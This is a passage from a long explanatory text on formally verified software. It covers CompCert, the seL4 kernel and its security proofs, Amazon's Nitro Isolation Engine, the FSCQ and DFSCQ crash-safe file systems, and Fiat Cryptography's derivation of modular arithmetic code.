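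If the third line were `c = a + b`, then a and b would both be live after the second line and would need separate registers. In general, the compiler builds a graph with a node for every temporary and an edge between any two that must not share a register or stack slot. It then "colours" the graph by giving each node a register or stack slot different from those of the nodes it is connected to. Finding a good colouring is hard, and the clever methods for it are hard to prove correct.

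CompCert runs an unverified colouring program and then checks the result with a short function that Leroy proved correct. If two connected nodes have the same colour, compilation stops with an error. Bugs in the colouring program therefore can't cause wrong code. Checking the output of each translation, instead of proving the translator correct, is called translation validation. A tactic and a proof checker divide the work in the same way.

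### CompCert's speed and the price of its proof

Leroy compared CompCert with version 4.0.1 of GCC, the standard free C compiler, on a small set of test programs he had assembled. On average, CompCert's code ran 7% slower than GCC's at GCC's first optimization level and 12% slower than at its second. It ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code. Leroy says the test set is too small for definite conclusions. GCC has also improved a great deal since then.

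For safety-critical software, the comparison with unoptimized code may matter most. Leroy reports that companies in this field sometimes turn off all optimizations and review the assembly code by hand because they don't trust the optimizer. With a verified optimizer, they can turn optimizations back on and regain the lost speed.

The CompCert development had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years. The compiler itself was 14% of these lines, about 5,900. The semantics of the languages took up 10%, and the remaining 76% were proof, a little more than five lines for each line of compiler.

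The trusted base still included the parser, the assembler and the linker, as well as Rocq's extraction and the OCaml compiler that built CompCert. Leroy considers the semantics of C and PowerPC the most delicate parts, because nobody can prove that they agree with the C standard or with the chip. Some outside evidence comes from *The Future of Compiler Correctness*, an essay by a researcher whose group tests compilers with randomly generated C programs. The group found bugs that silently produced wrong code in every C compiler it tested, but CompCert's were all in the unverified part that reads and type-checks the source. Three other bugs made CompCert emit incorrect assembly, which the assembler rejected.

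### Three descriptions of the same kernel

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with full control over the hardware, so a bug there can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much as possible out of this privileged part. It manages memory, switches between running threads and passes messages. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that authorizes that action. The kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

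CompCert's specification came almost for free, since the definitions of C and PowerPC determine what a compiler between them must do. A new kernel has no such definition, so the seL4 team wrote one. This abstract specification describes the effect of every system call without saying how the kernel achieves it. For the scheduler, which decides what runs next, it amounts to this:

    switch to any runnable thread, or to the idle thread

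The executable specification adds the method, which is to search the queues of threads from the highest priority to the lowest and take the first runnable thread. The team generated this specification automatically from a prototype written in Haskell, which the operating-system developers could run on a simulated machine long before the kernel was finished. Finally, the team rewrote the prototype in C by hand, using pointers and tightly packed data for speed.

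Two proofs link the three descriptions. The first shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, meaning that it never does anything the abstract specification doesn't allow. The second shows that the C code refines the executable specification in the same way. Both are simulation proofs, but they run in the opposite direction from Leroy's, where he starts with a step of the source program and finds the matching step of the compiled code. Because the abstract specification often allows more than one outcome, the seL4 team starts with a step of the more detailed version and looks for a step of the more abstract one that permits it.

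Say threads A, B and C can run and B has the highest priority. The executable specification switches to B, which is one of the permitted choices. If it switched to a blocked thread, no permitted step would match, and the proof would fail.

seL4's abstract specification constrains the scheduler very little. A kernel that always switched to the idle thread and never ran anything else would satisfy it. The more detailed executable specification rules this out, and the C code refines that specification too, so the C code can't behave this way either. But anyone who wants to know how seL4 schedules threads has to read the executable specification.

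Invariants, which here have to hold before and after every kernel call, took about 80% of the effort in the proof that links the two specifications. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them. A simple one is that the links in a doubly linked list of threads point back to the right neighbours. Any function that writes to memory might damage the list by accident, so the proof has to cover the whole kernel, not just the functions meant to change the list. Deleting an object is harder still, because the kernel must never be left with a reference to memory that now holds something else.

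As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and never gets stuck in an infinite loop. The proof assumes user programs can do anything to the memory they can reach, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

The team also designed the kernel to make the proof feasible. seL4 keeps interrupts off during most of its work and checks for them at a few chosen points, so the team did not have to prove that every line is safe to interrupt. The verified version runs on a single processor core. The programmers avoided several features of C, such as taking the address of a local variable. In the team's view, the proof reduced speed only slightly, and some of the restrictions led to a cleaner design. Work on the proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, after 16 had been found in early use.

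### Proving that programs cannot interfere with each other

The specification of a whole kernel is long, and reading it is not enough to tell whether one program can tamper with another, so the team proved security properties about the specification itself.

The person who sets up a system writes a policy that divides the system's programs and memory into groups and lists what each group may do to the others, such as read, write or send messages. One theorem shows that no program can gain more authority than the policy gives it. Another, called integrity, shows that a program can change only what the policy lets it change. Both hold only for policies that meet certain conditions, such as not letting an untrusted program hand its capabilities to another group.

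These proofs took 7.4 person-months, a small fraction of the effort for the kernel proof, because the team worked only with the abstract specification. The C code does nothing that the specification doesn't allow, so if no permitted step violates integrity, no step of the C code does either. The team estimates that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

Confidentiality was harder because reading a secret leaves no trace in the memory that held it, so proving it requires comparing two runs. If two states of the machine look the same to program A and differ only in program B's private data, they must still look the same to A after the kernel takes a step in each. Otherwise, the kernel has leaked information about B to A.

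Refinement doesn't automatically preserve this property. For example, a kernel's scheduler could run thread X next if a secret bit is 0 and thread Y if it is 1. The abstract specification allows either choice, so this kernel refines it, yet anyone who sees which thread ran learns the secret. The team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. They spent another 1.8 person-months on the scheduler and 20.4 on the confidentiality proof.

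### Checking the compiled kernel

The seL4 proof covered the C code, so GCC could still have introduced a bug when compiling it. Using CompCert instead, which works after minor changes to seL4, may not rule this out, because kernel programmers deliberately break some of the rules of C. For example, seL4 turns plain integers into pointers to manage memory. Klein and colleagues understand CompCert's semantics to treat this as undefined, in which case the source "goes wrong" and Leroy's theorem no longer applies. Neither proof covered the linker, and the first kernel they built with CompCert crashed because their instructions to the linker relied on GCC-specific behavior.

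They decided to check GCC's output instead. The check has three steps:

1. For each function in the compiled kernel, a tool derives a mathematical description of what its machine code does, using a detailed model of ARM processors from Cambridge.
2. Other tools translate this description and the semantics of the original C function into the same simple language, in which a function is a graph of steps.
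3. Two automatic solvers try to prove that the machine code does only what the C function allows. For loops, the tool looks for points where the two versions can be matched up, and the proof uses induction over the visits to those points.

This is translation validation again, but unlike Leroy, the seL4 team didn't prove its checking tool correct. They have to trust the tool and the two solvers, but no longer GCC, the linker or even their own reading of the C standard. If they had misunderstood a feature of C, the machine code would not match their version of the function, and the check would fail. If the check passes, the kernel behaves as proved, even if their reading of C differs from the standard.

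With GCC's first level of optimization, the check succeeded for all functions in the original proof except those that access the hardware directly, which the proof had always assumed to be correct. At the second level, which the team normally uses, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions in the attempt Klein and colleagues report. Staying at the first level makes most system calls roughly 15 to 25% slower. Some code had no proof at either level, including the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly for code that the proof assumes to be correct.

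### What a verified line of code cost

Klein and colleagues count 2.2 person-years for writing seL4 and 20.5 for proving it correct down to the C code. Of the proof effort, nine person-years went into general tools and libraries that other projects can use. They put the total cost at $362 per line of C. Spread over 8,700 lines, this implies about $140,000 per person-year. The table applies the same price to CompCert and counts 220 working days in a year:

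| | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | about 5,900 lines of Rocq | 8,700 lines of C |
| Proofs and specifications | about 36,000 lines | about 200,000 lines |
| Total labour, including the program | about 3 person-years | 22.7 person-years |
| Labour per line of program | 0.1 days | 0.6 days |
| Cost per line of program | about $70 | $362 |

The comparison is rough because a line of Rocq usually does more than a line of C, and both teams estimated part of their work afterwards. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, also notes that the proof covers only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, which raises the ratio from 23 lines of proof per line of C to about 27.

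The tools explain part of this large difference. CompCert is also written in Rocq's own language, so Leroy could reason about it directly, as in the proofs about lists and arithmetic expressions. The seL4 team first had to build a mathematical model of C, including its pointers and raw memory. Another reason is that a compiler's passes are fairly independent of each other, whereas almost everything in a small kernel depends on everything else.

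The two theorems also differ in scope. Leroy's is about a compiler, so it applies to every program CompCert accepts. But it guarantees only that the assembly code does what the source does, so any bug in the source carries over to the output. The seL4 theorem establishes what a single program, the kernel, does. Other software benefits only indirectly, because the kernel isolates programs from one another.

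A programmer who edits a C program can recompile it with CompCert without needing a new proof, whereas a change to seL4 means repairing the kernel's proof. Small optimizations that took about a day to write took two or three days to verify, and a fast path for common messages took five person-months. By 2014, after adding several features and security proofs, the team was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications.

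Klein and colleagues, who already had the tools and the experience, expected a second kernel to be much cheaper. They estimated eight person-years for the kernel and its proof together, or $127 per line, about twice what a standard cost model predicts for a similar kernel with no proof.

### Verified systems in production

The largest recent deployment is at Amazon. Its cloud service runs virtual machines for different customers on the same computers, and a program called a hypervisor isolates them from each other. Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor also handled device drivers and business rules, which made it too complicated to verify. So the company moved the isolation into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and removed the hypervisor's direct access to customer data. The hypervisor now has to go through the engine for every operation that touches a virtual machine, and the engine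 checks each request. A microkernel likewise keeps the critical part small enough to verify.

Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced the proof with about 260,000 lines of Isabelle. The proof had grown to 330,000 lines by the time the engine became generally available, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. Amazon wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust, a language that already prevents many memory errors, and proved that the engine's functions meet their specifications and always terminate. Amazon also proved integrity and confidentiality, the latter by comparing pairs of states, as in the seL4 proof. The engine has been running on all servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor since June 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that no other major public cloud had offered formally verified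 isolation before.

The claim to be first depends on the word "commercial". Columbia Engineering (2021) had already presented SeKVM, a research system, as the first formally verified system for cloud computing. Amazon's proof is also more limited than its headlines suggest. Saidi writes in the launch announcement, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, that the verification covers the calls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and that Amazon will extend it to the other major components. Mulligan had earlier written that the engine behaves as specified for all operations, but I would go by Saidi's later and more modest statement. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler is correct, and the seL4 team worked for two person-years to remove the same kind of assumption. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs.

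CompCert and seL4 are also used outside research, on a smaller scale. The German company AbsInt sells CompCert, and the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen used it for the control software of emergency generators in nuclear power stations. Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter with seL4 on its mission computer in a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* notes that the seL4 proofs have been extended since 2009 to more hardware, including Intel's 64-bit processors. The proofs do not apply when a company runs seL4 on hardware they don't cover, or on several cores at once, though the kernel is still well designed.

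Outside cryptography, there are still few other verified systems as large as CompCert and seL4. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that for most systems, the bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Writing such proofs takes PhD-level training, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can do it.

Whether $362 per line is expensive depends on the alternative. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the sixth of seven levels in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. The seL4 proof cost less and gives more assurance. But very little software is certified at that level, and for everything else the alternative is ordinary testing.

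*The Future of Compiler Correctness* estimates that using a verified compiler in a safety-critical project would remove very little of that testing effort, because most tests check for mistakes that have nothing to do with the compiler. Even with a fully verified set of tools, it puts the saving at 30% at most. This is one expert's guess, but it fits what the theorems cover, since a team that uses CompCert still has to find the bugs in its own source code.

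Kleppmann adds that bugs usually hurt users rather than the developer who would pay for a proof. Amazon is an exception because it runs the isolation engine on its own servers and would lose business if one customer could read another's data. The engine is also small, and Amazon can spread the cost of a single proof over every Graviton5 server it operates.

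## FSCQ, a file system proved to survive crashes

A file system, the part of an operating system that arranges a disk into files and directories, must leave the disk usable no matter when the machine stops. Many of its operations change several places on the disk, and a crash between two of these changes can destroy data. The CompCert and seL4 theorems do not cover power failures, but a programmer can rerun an interrupted compilation, and seL4 keeps nothing on disk.

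Even mature Linux file systems have had bugs of this kind. Testing finds some of them, but nobody can test a crash at every point of every sequence of operations. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) presented the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covers crashes. The six researchers, including Chlipala, wrote both FSCQ and its proof in Rocq. The paper won a best-paper award at SOSP, a leading conference on operating systems, and a Test of Time Award ten years later.

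### Hoare triples and separation logic

A sorting function takes a list and returns another list. A file system changes storage that already exists, so its specification has to describe the storage before and after. The usual form for this is the Hoare triple:

    {P} program {Q}

The triple means that if the precondition P holds when the program starts, the postcondition Q holds when it finishes.

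Suppose a program creates a file called `notes` in an empty directory. Block 7 of the disk records whether file number 12 is free, and block 9 lists the contents of the directory. Real blocks hold much more than this, usually 4 kilobytes. If `7 ↦ free` means that block 7 contains "free", the triple is:

    {7 ↦ free  ⋆  9 ↦ empty}
       write 7 taken
       write 9 notes
    {7 ↦ taken  ⋆  9 ↦ notes}

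The star comes from separation logic, which researchers first developed for programs that change memory. `P ⋆ Q` means that the storage splits into two parts that share no blocks, with P true of one part and Q true of the other.

An ordinary "and" would be too weak. Suppose we know only that block a contains "free" and block b contains "free". They might be the same block, and then a write to a would also change b. The star rules this out, so the rule for writing can be short:

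    {a ↦ old  ⋆  rest}  write a new  {a ↦ new  ⋆  rest}

`rest` can be any statement about the other blocks. For the first write in the example, a is 7 and `rest` is `9 ↦ empty`, so the disk afterwards satisfies `7 ↦ taken ⋆ 9 ↦ empty`. For the second write, a is 9 and `rest` is `7 ↦ taken`, and the rule gives the postcondition. The millions of other blocks on a real disk also go into `rest`, so the proof never has to list them. FSCQ's tactics do most of this matching automatically and check that each step's postcondition implies the next step's precondition.

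### What a power failure breaks

A Hoare triple guarantees nothing about a program that stops halfway. If the power fails after the first write, file number 12 is taken but no directory lists it, so the file system has lost that number.

To work faster, a disk also buffers writes and may carry them out in a different order. After a crash, block 9 may list `notes` while block 7 still has number 12 as free. The next new file could then get the same number, and two names would refer to one file.

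Chen and colleagues therefore add a third condition to the triple, a crash condition, which describes every state in which the machine might stop. For one write to a disk without a buffer, it is simple:

    before:    a ↦ old  ⋆  rest
    after:     a ↦ new  ⋆  rest
    crash:     (a ↦ old  ⋆  rest)  or  (a ↦ new  ⋆  rest)

To model the buffer, they give each block a latest value and a set of earlier values. Reading the block returns the latest value, but after a crash the block may contain the latest value or any earlier one. The command `sync` waits until the latest value is on the disk and discards the earlier ones. If a program writes to blocks 7 and 9 without a `sync`, a crash can leave any of four combinations of old and new contents, and only two are acceptable.

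### The write-ahead log

The standard remedy, which Linux's ext4 file system also uses, is a write-ahead log. The file system first saves a complete copy of the changes elsewhere on the disk and only then touches the blocks themselves. FSCQ reserves an area for these copies and one block for a header, which holds the number of copies and the blocks they belong to. Creating `notes` takes four steps:

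1. Write the new contents of blocks 7 and 9 to the log area, then `sync`.
2. Write the header "2 copies, for blocks 7 and 9", then `sync`.
3. Write the new contents to blocks 7 and 9 themselves, then `sync`.
4. Set the number in the header back to 0, then `sync`.

After a crash, a recovery procedure reads the header. If the number is 0, it has nothing to copy. Otherwise it copies the saved contents to their blocks, calls `sync`, sets the number to 0 and calls `sync` again.

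| Power fails during | Number in the header | Blocks 7 and 9 before recovery | Blocks 7 and 9 after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | free, empty | free, empty |
| Step 2 | 0 or 2 | free, empty | free, empty if the number is 0; taken, notes if it is 2 |
| Step 3 | 2 | any of the four combinations | taken, notes |
| Step 4 | 2 or 0 | taken, notes | taken, notes |

Either both changes survive or neither does, depending on whether the header reached the disk in step 2. The header fits in one block, and Chen and colleagues assume that the disk writes a block completely or not at all.

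Programmers can easily forget a `sync`, and the bug may stay hidden for years. Without the `sync` in step 1, the header could reach the disk before the copies, and recovery would fill blocks 7 and 9 with data left over from an earlier operation. Without the one in step 2, the disk could change block 7 before it wrote the header. A crash at that moment would leave block 7 new, block 9 old and the number 0 in the header, so recovery would not repair anything. In both cases the program has a crash state that its crash condition doesn't allow, so the proof fails.

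The power can also fail during recovery. Copying the same contents a second time does no harm, so the procedure can start again from the beginning. In the proof, the recovery procedure's crash condition implies the procedure's precondition. Chen and colleagues first tried a design modelled on CompCert's chain of languages. They abandoned it partly because they had not yet thought of crash conditions and found it hard to prove that recovery can safely be repeated.

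The final theorem covers the program and the recovery procedure together. If the program finishes without a crash, both blocks hold their new values. If the machine crashes, even several times, and recovery eventually finishes, both blocks hold their new values or both hold their old ones. The first guarantee is necessary because a log that always discarded the changes would satisfy the second. Nobody can prove that recovery will finish, since the power may keep failing.

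### From two blocks to a file system

FSCQ runs each system call, such as creating or renaming a file, as one transaction of this kind. Only the log has to handle crashes and the disk's buffer. The code above it works with a simpler imaginary disk, on which each block has exactly one value. Chen and colleagues also apply the star at the higher levels, for example to the bytes in a file.

This division made changes easier. The first version of FSCQ assumed a disk without a buffer. To support buffered writes, the group had to change more than half of the log's code and proofs and about 1,000 lines of the underlying framework, but nothing above the log.

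FSCQ also keeps recently used blocks in memory and must drop one when space runs out. An unverified function chooses the block, and verified code checks the choice, as in CompCert's register allocation.

The top-level specification describes a tree of directories and files. If `rename` succeeds, the file has moved to its new place. If it returns an error, the tree is unchanged. After a crash, the tree is in one of these two states. A version of `rename` that always returned an error would satisfy this specification, just as a compiler that rejects every program would satisfy Leroy's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that FSCQ may report that the disk is full when it isn't.

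The whole development has 31,397 lines of Rocq. Code and proof are too interwoven to count separately, but the file system of xv6, a teaching operating system, has about the same features and is around 3,000 lines of C. Several researchers worked on FSCQ for about a year and a half and spent most of that time on specifications and proofs. Rocq took 11 hours to check the proofs on a laptop processor. The paper doesn't give the effort in person-years, so the effort per line can't be compared with seL4's.

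### Extraction to Haskell

Rocq can evaluate programs, but it cannot operate a disk. The group therefore used extraction to translate FSCQ into Haskell, another functional language. Extraction keeps the parts of a program that compute something and drops the proofs. For example, a sorting function that returns a list and a proof that the list is sorted becomes a function that returns only the list.

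Programs in Rocq's language cannot overwrite a variable in memory, so FSCQ's functions take the contents of the cache as an argument and return an updated version. The Haskell code works the same way.

The group ran FSCQ under Linux through FUSE, an interface that lets an ordinary program act as a file system. Unmodified software worked on FSCQ, including the editors vim and emacs, the compiler GCC and a mail server.

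None of this connecting software has a correctness proof. The trusted base includes the extraction step, the Haskell compiler and runtime system, the FUSE library and Linux itself. It also includes most of the 750 lines of Haskell that the group wrote by hand for a driver and for faster versions of some basic operations. The code that chooses which cached block to drop does not have to be trusted, because the verified check covers its choice.

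The theorem also assumes that the disk writes whole blocks, returns what was last written, and does not finish a `sync` before the data is safe. It does not cover a disk that breaks these assumptions, for example by damaging stored data, or a machine that keeps running with wrong values in memory after a fault.

To check the specification and the unproved parts, Chen and colleagues recorded every disk write during a short series of file operations and constructed all 320 states in which a crash could have left the disk. After recovery, these states yielded 10 distinct file systems, all acceptable.

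FSCQ was slower than ext4 even when the group set ext4 to wait for the disk after every system call, as FSCQ does. Delivering one email took 118 milliseconds on FSCQ, 103 on xv6's file system and 64 on ext4. Most of the gap between FSCQ and ext4 comes from FSCQ's simple log. One email needs ten transactions, each with the four `sync` commands listed above, and a `sync` takes about 2.8 milliseconds on the test's solid-state drive, so the `sync` commands alone take about 112 milliseconds. ext4 needs only two `sync` commands per transaction because it postpones steps 3 and 4. By default, ext4 doesn't wait for the disk at all and is much faster still.

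### DFSCQ and delayed writes

Ordinary file systems collect changes in memory and write them to disk later in batches. A program calls `fsync` when it needs its data on disk immediately. Many file systems also bypass the log when writing file contents, to avoid writing them twice.

Such optimizations can interact badly. In ext4, bypassing the log while also protecting it with checksums could expose deleted data. When a file grows, the file system clears an unused block and then records that the block belongs to the file. With both optimizations on, the disk could reverse these steps, and after a crash a user might find somebody else's deleted data in a new file. The developers took six years to discover the bug, and fixed it by forbidding the combination. Chen, Chajed and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification*, use it to motivate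 DFSCQ, a successor to FSCQ that has both optimizations and a proof that they work together.

They first had to work out what to prove, because the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems is vague about crashes. Their specification describes the file system as a sequence of trees, one for each change since the last `fsync`. Suppose a program creates a directory `d`, creates a file `f` in it, and renames the file to `g`:

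    (nothing)   →   d   →   d/f   →   d/g

A crash may leave any of these four trees, but it can't leave both `f` and `g`, or lose the file once the later tree is on disk. Calling `fsync` shortens the sequence to its last tree. File contents follow a looser rule because they bypass the log. A write to an existing file applies to that file in every tree that contains it. Until the program flushes the data, a crash may leave old contents under a new name or new contents under an old name.

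Application programmers can use this specification in their own proofs. Many programs replace a file by writing the new version to a temporary file, flushing its contents, renaming it over the original and calling `fsync` on the directory. If a program doesn't flush the contents, the rename may reach the disk before they do, and a crash can leave an empty file. Chen and colleagues proved that the full procedure is safe on DFSCQ. They had first tried to prove this with a specification in terms of disk blocks, but gave up because it was too complicated.

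The attempt also exposed mistakes in DFSCQ's specification. The description of `read` did not relate the data it returns to the contents of the file. The code was correct and its proof was valid, but with that specification nobody could have proved much about a program that reads files. The group corrected the specification and repaired the proof without changing the code.

Two different pieces of data can have the same checksum, and recovery might accept a damaged log because of such a collision. An axiom that collisions never happen would introduce a contradiction, since there are more possible inputs than checksums, and would make the proofs worthless. Chen and colleagues instead define a checksum function that runs forever if a collision occurs. Their theorems describe only operations that finish, so the proofs need no axiom. The real function returns an answer even when there is a collision,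 so users have to trust that one is too unlikely to matter.

DFSCQ has 83,927 lines of code, specifications and proofs. Five people worked on it part-time over two years. On a fast solid-state drive, it wrote large files at 103 megabytes per second, compared with 295 for ext4, and created 1,618 small files per second, compared with 4,977 for ext4. Their speeds were much closer on a hard disk and a cheaper solid-state drive, where the disk takes up more of the time than the Haskell code. DFSCQ handles only one system call at a time. Its trusted base is still large, and a standard stress test crashed it through a bug in the unproved code that connects it to FUSE.

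### DiskSec and confidentiality

A specification that leaves a choice open can let a secret leak, as with seL4's scheduler. The natural specification for listing a directory allows the names in any order, so a malicious file system could return them alphabetically if a secret file contains the letter "a" and in reverse otherwise. To rule out such leaks, a confidentiality proof again has to compare two runs.

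seL4's confidentiality theorem requires complete isolation between the groups it protects, which is too strict for a file system, because people use file systems to share things. İleri, Chajed and colleagues, in *Proving confidentiality in a file system using DISKSEC*, chose a weaker property. Someone without permission to read a file must not learn anything about its contents, but may learn its name and length. The owner remains free to copy the contents into a public file. DiskSec, published in 2018, is their framework for proving this, and they used it to build SFSCQ, a version of DFSCQ.

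Comparing two runs directly through thousands of lines of code would have been very laborious. DiskSec reduces the work by treating each block of a private file as if it were sealed in an envelope. Most of the file system only moves blocks around without opening the envelopes. The code that handles `read` and `write` does open them, and the developers must prove that it does so only for users with permission. A general theorem about DiskSec then covers most of the comparison between runs. The envelopes exist only in the proof, so they add no overhead when the file system runs.

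Crashes can also leak data. A malicious file system could write data to disk immediately if a secret bit is 1 and delay the write if it is 0. Someone who waits for a crash could learn the bit from whether recent changes survived. To rule this out, İleri and colleagues compare runs that make the same random choices and crash at the same point, and require that the results look the same to anyone without permission.

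The fully proved version of SFSCQ doesn't let users change a file's permissions. A newer version does, but İleri and colleagues had not yet repaired all of its proofs. As with seL4, the confidentiality theorem does not cover timing.

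## Fiat Cryptography, verified code in web browsers

The most widely used code from Chlipala's group does arithmetic on very large whole numbers. Browsers run this code when they open HTTPS connections, the encrypted kind that most websites use. The browser and the server first agree on a secret key, and the server proves its identity with a digital signature. They then encrypt the data with a different method that takes much less computation. The opening steps happen only once per connection, but browsers open many short connections, so the speed of these steps still matters.

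Most of the work in them is arithmetic modulo a prime p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. An elliptic curve is a set of points on which cryptographers define a kind of addition, and two such curves dominate in practice. Curve25519 uses the prime 2^255 − 19, and P-256 uses 2^256 − 2^224 + 2^192 + 2^96 − 1. Both primes have nearly 80 digits.

### Why experts kept rewriting the same arithmetic

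A typical processor works on 64-bit words, so a program has to split these numbers into pieces. It multiplies every piece of one number by every piece of the other, then adds up the results and carries, as in long multiplication. The best way to split a number depends on the prime and the processor. The running time must not depend on the numbers, because they may be secret.

General-purpose code was too slow, so specialists wrote out each step by hand. Chlipala recalls in an article by Caldwell that one of a small group of experts would rewrite the code from scratch in C or assembly whenever the prime changed.

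Even these experts made mistakes. For *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019), Erbsen, Philipoom, Chlipala and colleagues searched bug trackers and other sources and stopped after finding 26 bugs in optimized cryptographic code. Seven were errors in carrying, two of which they marked as exploitable. In one program for digital signatures, one of 16,184 repetitive handwritten lines added a carry to the wrong piece.

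Random tests are poor at finding such bugs because a wrong carry may matter only for very rare inputs. A random test had at most about a 1 in 54 million chance of triggering one bug in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The programmer who introduced another OpenSSL bug attributed it to a math error.

### Reducing a number without dividing

Division is slow, so fast code for these primes avoids it. The trick is easiest to see with the small prime 29, which is 2^5 − 3. Suppose we want 20 × 17 modulo 29. The product is 340, and we split it at 32:

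    340 = 10 × 32 + 20

Since 32 is 29 + 3, it leaves the remainder 3, and we may replace it by 3:

    20 + 10 × 3 = 50

This is still larger than 29, so we repeat the step. Since 50 = 1 × 32 + 18, it becomes 1 × 3 + 18 = 21. Ordinary division confirms the answer, since 340 = 11 × 29 + 21.

Splitting a number at 32 takes almost no work on a computer. In binary, 340 is 101010100. The last five digits, 10100, are 20, and the digits before them, 1010, are 10. For a prime of the form 2^k − c, the general rule is:

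    a + 2^k × b   has the same remainder as   a + c × b

The two sides differ by b × (2^k − c), which is a multiple of the prime.

For 2^255 − 19, we would like to cut the number after 255 binary digits and multiply the upper part by 19. Pieces of 64 bits don't allow this directly, because four of them make 256 bits and the cut would fall inside a piece. So the standard method uses five pieces of 51 bits each:

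    t = t0 + 2^51 t1 + 2^102 t2 + 2^153 t3 + 2^204 t4

The product of s and t has a piece for each power of 2^51 up to 2^408. Everything from 2^255 upwards moves down by five places and picks up a factor of 19, which leaves five pieces again:

    r0 = s0 t0 + 19 (s1 t4 + s2 t3 + s3 t2 + s4 t1)
    r1 = s0 t1 + s1 t0 + 19 (s2 t4 + s3 t3 + s4 t2)
    r2 = s0 t2 + s1 t1 + s2 t0 + 19 (s3 t4 + s4 t3)
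    r3 = s0 t3 + s1 t2 + s2 t1 + s3 t0 + 19 s4 t4
    r4 = s0 t4 + s1 t3 + s2 t2 + s3 t1 + s4 t0

These pieces are now much longer than 51 bits, so the program has to carry. It keeps the lowest 51 bits of r0 and adds the rest to r1, then does the same with r1, and so on. It multiplies the overflow from r4 by 19 again and adds the result to r0. Additions need less carrying, because each 64-bit word has 13 unused bits, which let a program do a dozen additions in a row before it has to carry.

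On a 32-bit processor, the best split is ten pieces that alternate between 26 and 25 bits, so the program for the same prime is completely different.

This trick works poorly for the P-256 prime, so code for P-256 usually uses Montgomery reduction, which removes digits from the low end. Suppose we start with 57 in decimal, again modulo 29. Adding 7 × 29 = 203 gives 260 without changing the remainder. Dropping the zero then leaves 26, which is the result of dividing by 10 modulo 29. To compensate for these divisions, the program stores every number multiplied by a fixed factor R. The product of two stored numbers contains R twice, and the divisions remove one of them. Real code uses 2^64 in place of 10, so dropping a "digit" means ignoring a word.

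### Deriving code from a specification

Chlipala's group wanted to produce cryptographic code automatically, together with a proof that it was correct. It had already built a system called Fiat, which derives programs from their specifications by proved steps. Such programs are called "correct by construction" because they are proved as they are derived.

Fiat dates from 2015 and derives data structures mostly automatically. Chlipala names database-style queries and updates as its main case study. A derivation starts from a specification that describes the acceptable answers but gives no method, such as "return all orders from customer c". One step might store the orders in a list and search it, and a later step might replace the list with an index by customer. Each step needs a proof that the new version refines the previous one. The group later applied the same idea to parsers for binary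 file and network formats.

Fiat Cryptography is narrower and more predictable. Experts use the same few techniques for every prime, so the group could write them once as general algorithms and build a compiler that adapts them to each prime.

The general algorithms represent a number as a list of pairs, each with a weight and a value. The number 95 can be (10, 9), (1, 5), because 10 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 95. It can equally be (16, 5), (1, 15). To multiply two numbers, the algorithm combines every pair of the first with every pair of the second, multiplying weights with weights and values with values. For 95 × 12:

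    (10, 9), (1, 5)   times   (10, 1), (1, 2)
      = (100, 9), (10, 18), (10, 5), (1, 10)

These pairs add up to 900 + 180 + 50 + 10 = 1,140, the right answer, and nothing had to be carried. The multiplication algorithm takes three lines of Rocq. Its correctness theorem is:

    value (multiply x y) = value x × value y

The proof is a short induction that covers all weights and lengths. The reduction trick is just as simple in this form. The algorithm finds the pairs whose weight is a multiple of 2^k, divides those weights by 2^k and multiplies by c. Another function then sorts the pairs into the positions the machine will use, such as 1, 2^51 and 2^102.

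Proofs at this level save a great deal of work. An earlier project verified handwritten multiplication code directly, by annotating it until a solver could check every step. Erbsen and colleagues point out that the code for 2^255 − 19 needed 27 times as many annotations as the code for 2^127 − 1, although the algorithm and the reason it works are the same.

### Partial evaluation

An algorithm that builds and searches lists while a browser waits would be hopelessly slow. The lists disappear through partial evaluation, which means running the parts of a program whose inputs are already known and leaving the rest for later. Here is a function that adds two numbers piece by piece:

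    add (a :: as) (b :: bs)  = (a + b) :: add as bs
    add as []                = as
    add [] bs                = bs

Suppose we know that both numbers have three pieces, but not what the pieces are. We can still carry out every step that depends only on the length:

    add [a1, a2, a3] [b1, b2, b3]  =  [a1 + b1, a2 + b2, a3 + b3]

Three additions remain, and the compiler can give each result its own variable. In multiplication the weights are also known, so the compiler computes with them in advance, leaving a list of formulas like those for r0 to r4.

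At first, the group used Rocq for this step, since its proof checker can run programs. But Rocq left the results in an inconvenient order unless people wrote the general algorithms in a contorted style, in which each function passes its result to the next function instead of returning it. Compilation took from tens of seconds to a whole night, and for some larger primes Rocq ran out of time or memory.

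In an updated version of the paper, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020) replaced this step with their own compiler, written and proved correct in Rocq. Gross built a rewriting engine as part of the same effort. The version published in 2022 generates a verified compiler from a collection of rewriting rules, such as "x × 1 may become x", each with its own proof in Rocq. Chlipala reports that the engine made the Fiat Cryptography compiler itself "a lot faster". It also makes new optimizations easy to add, because someone only has to state the rule and prove it.

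### Bounds analysis

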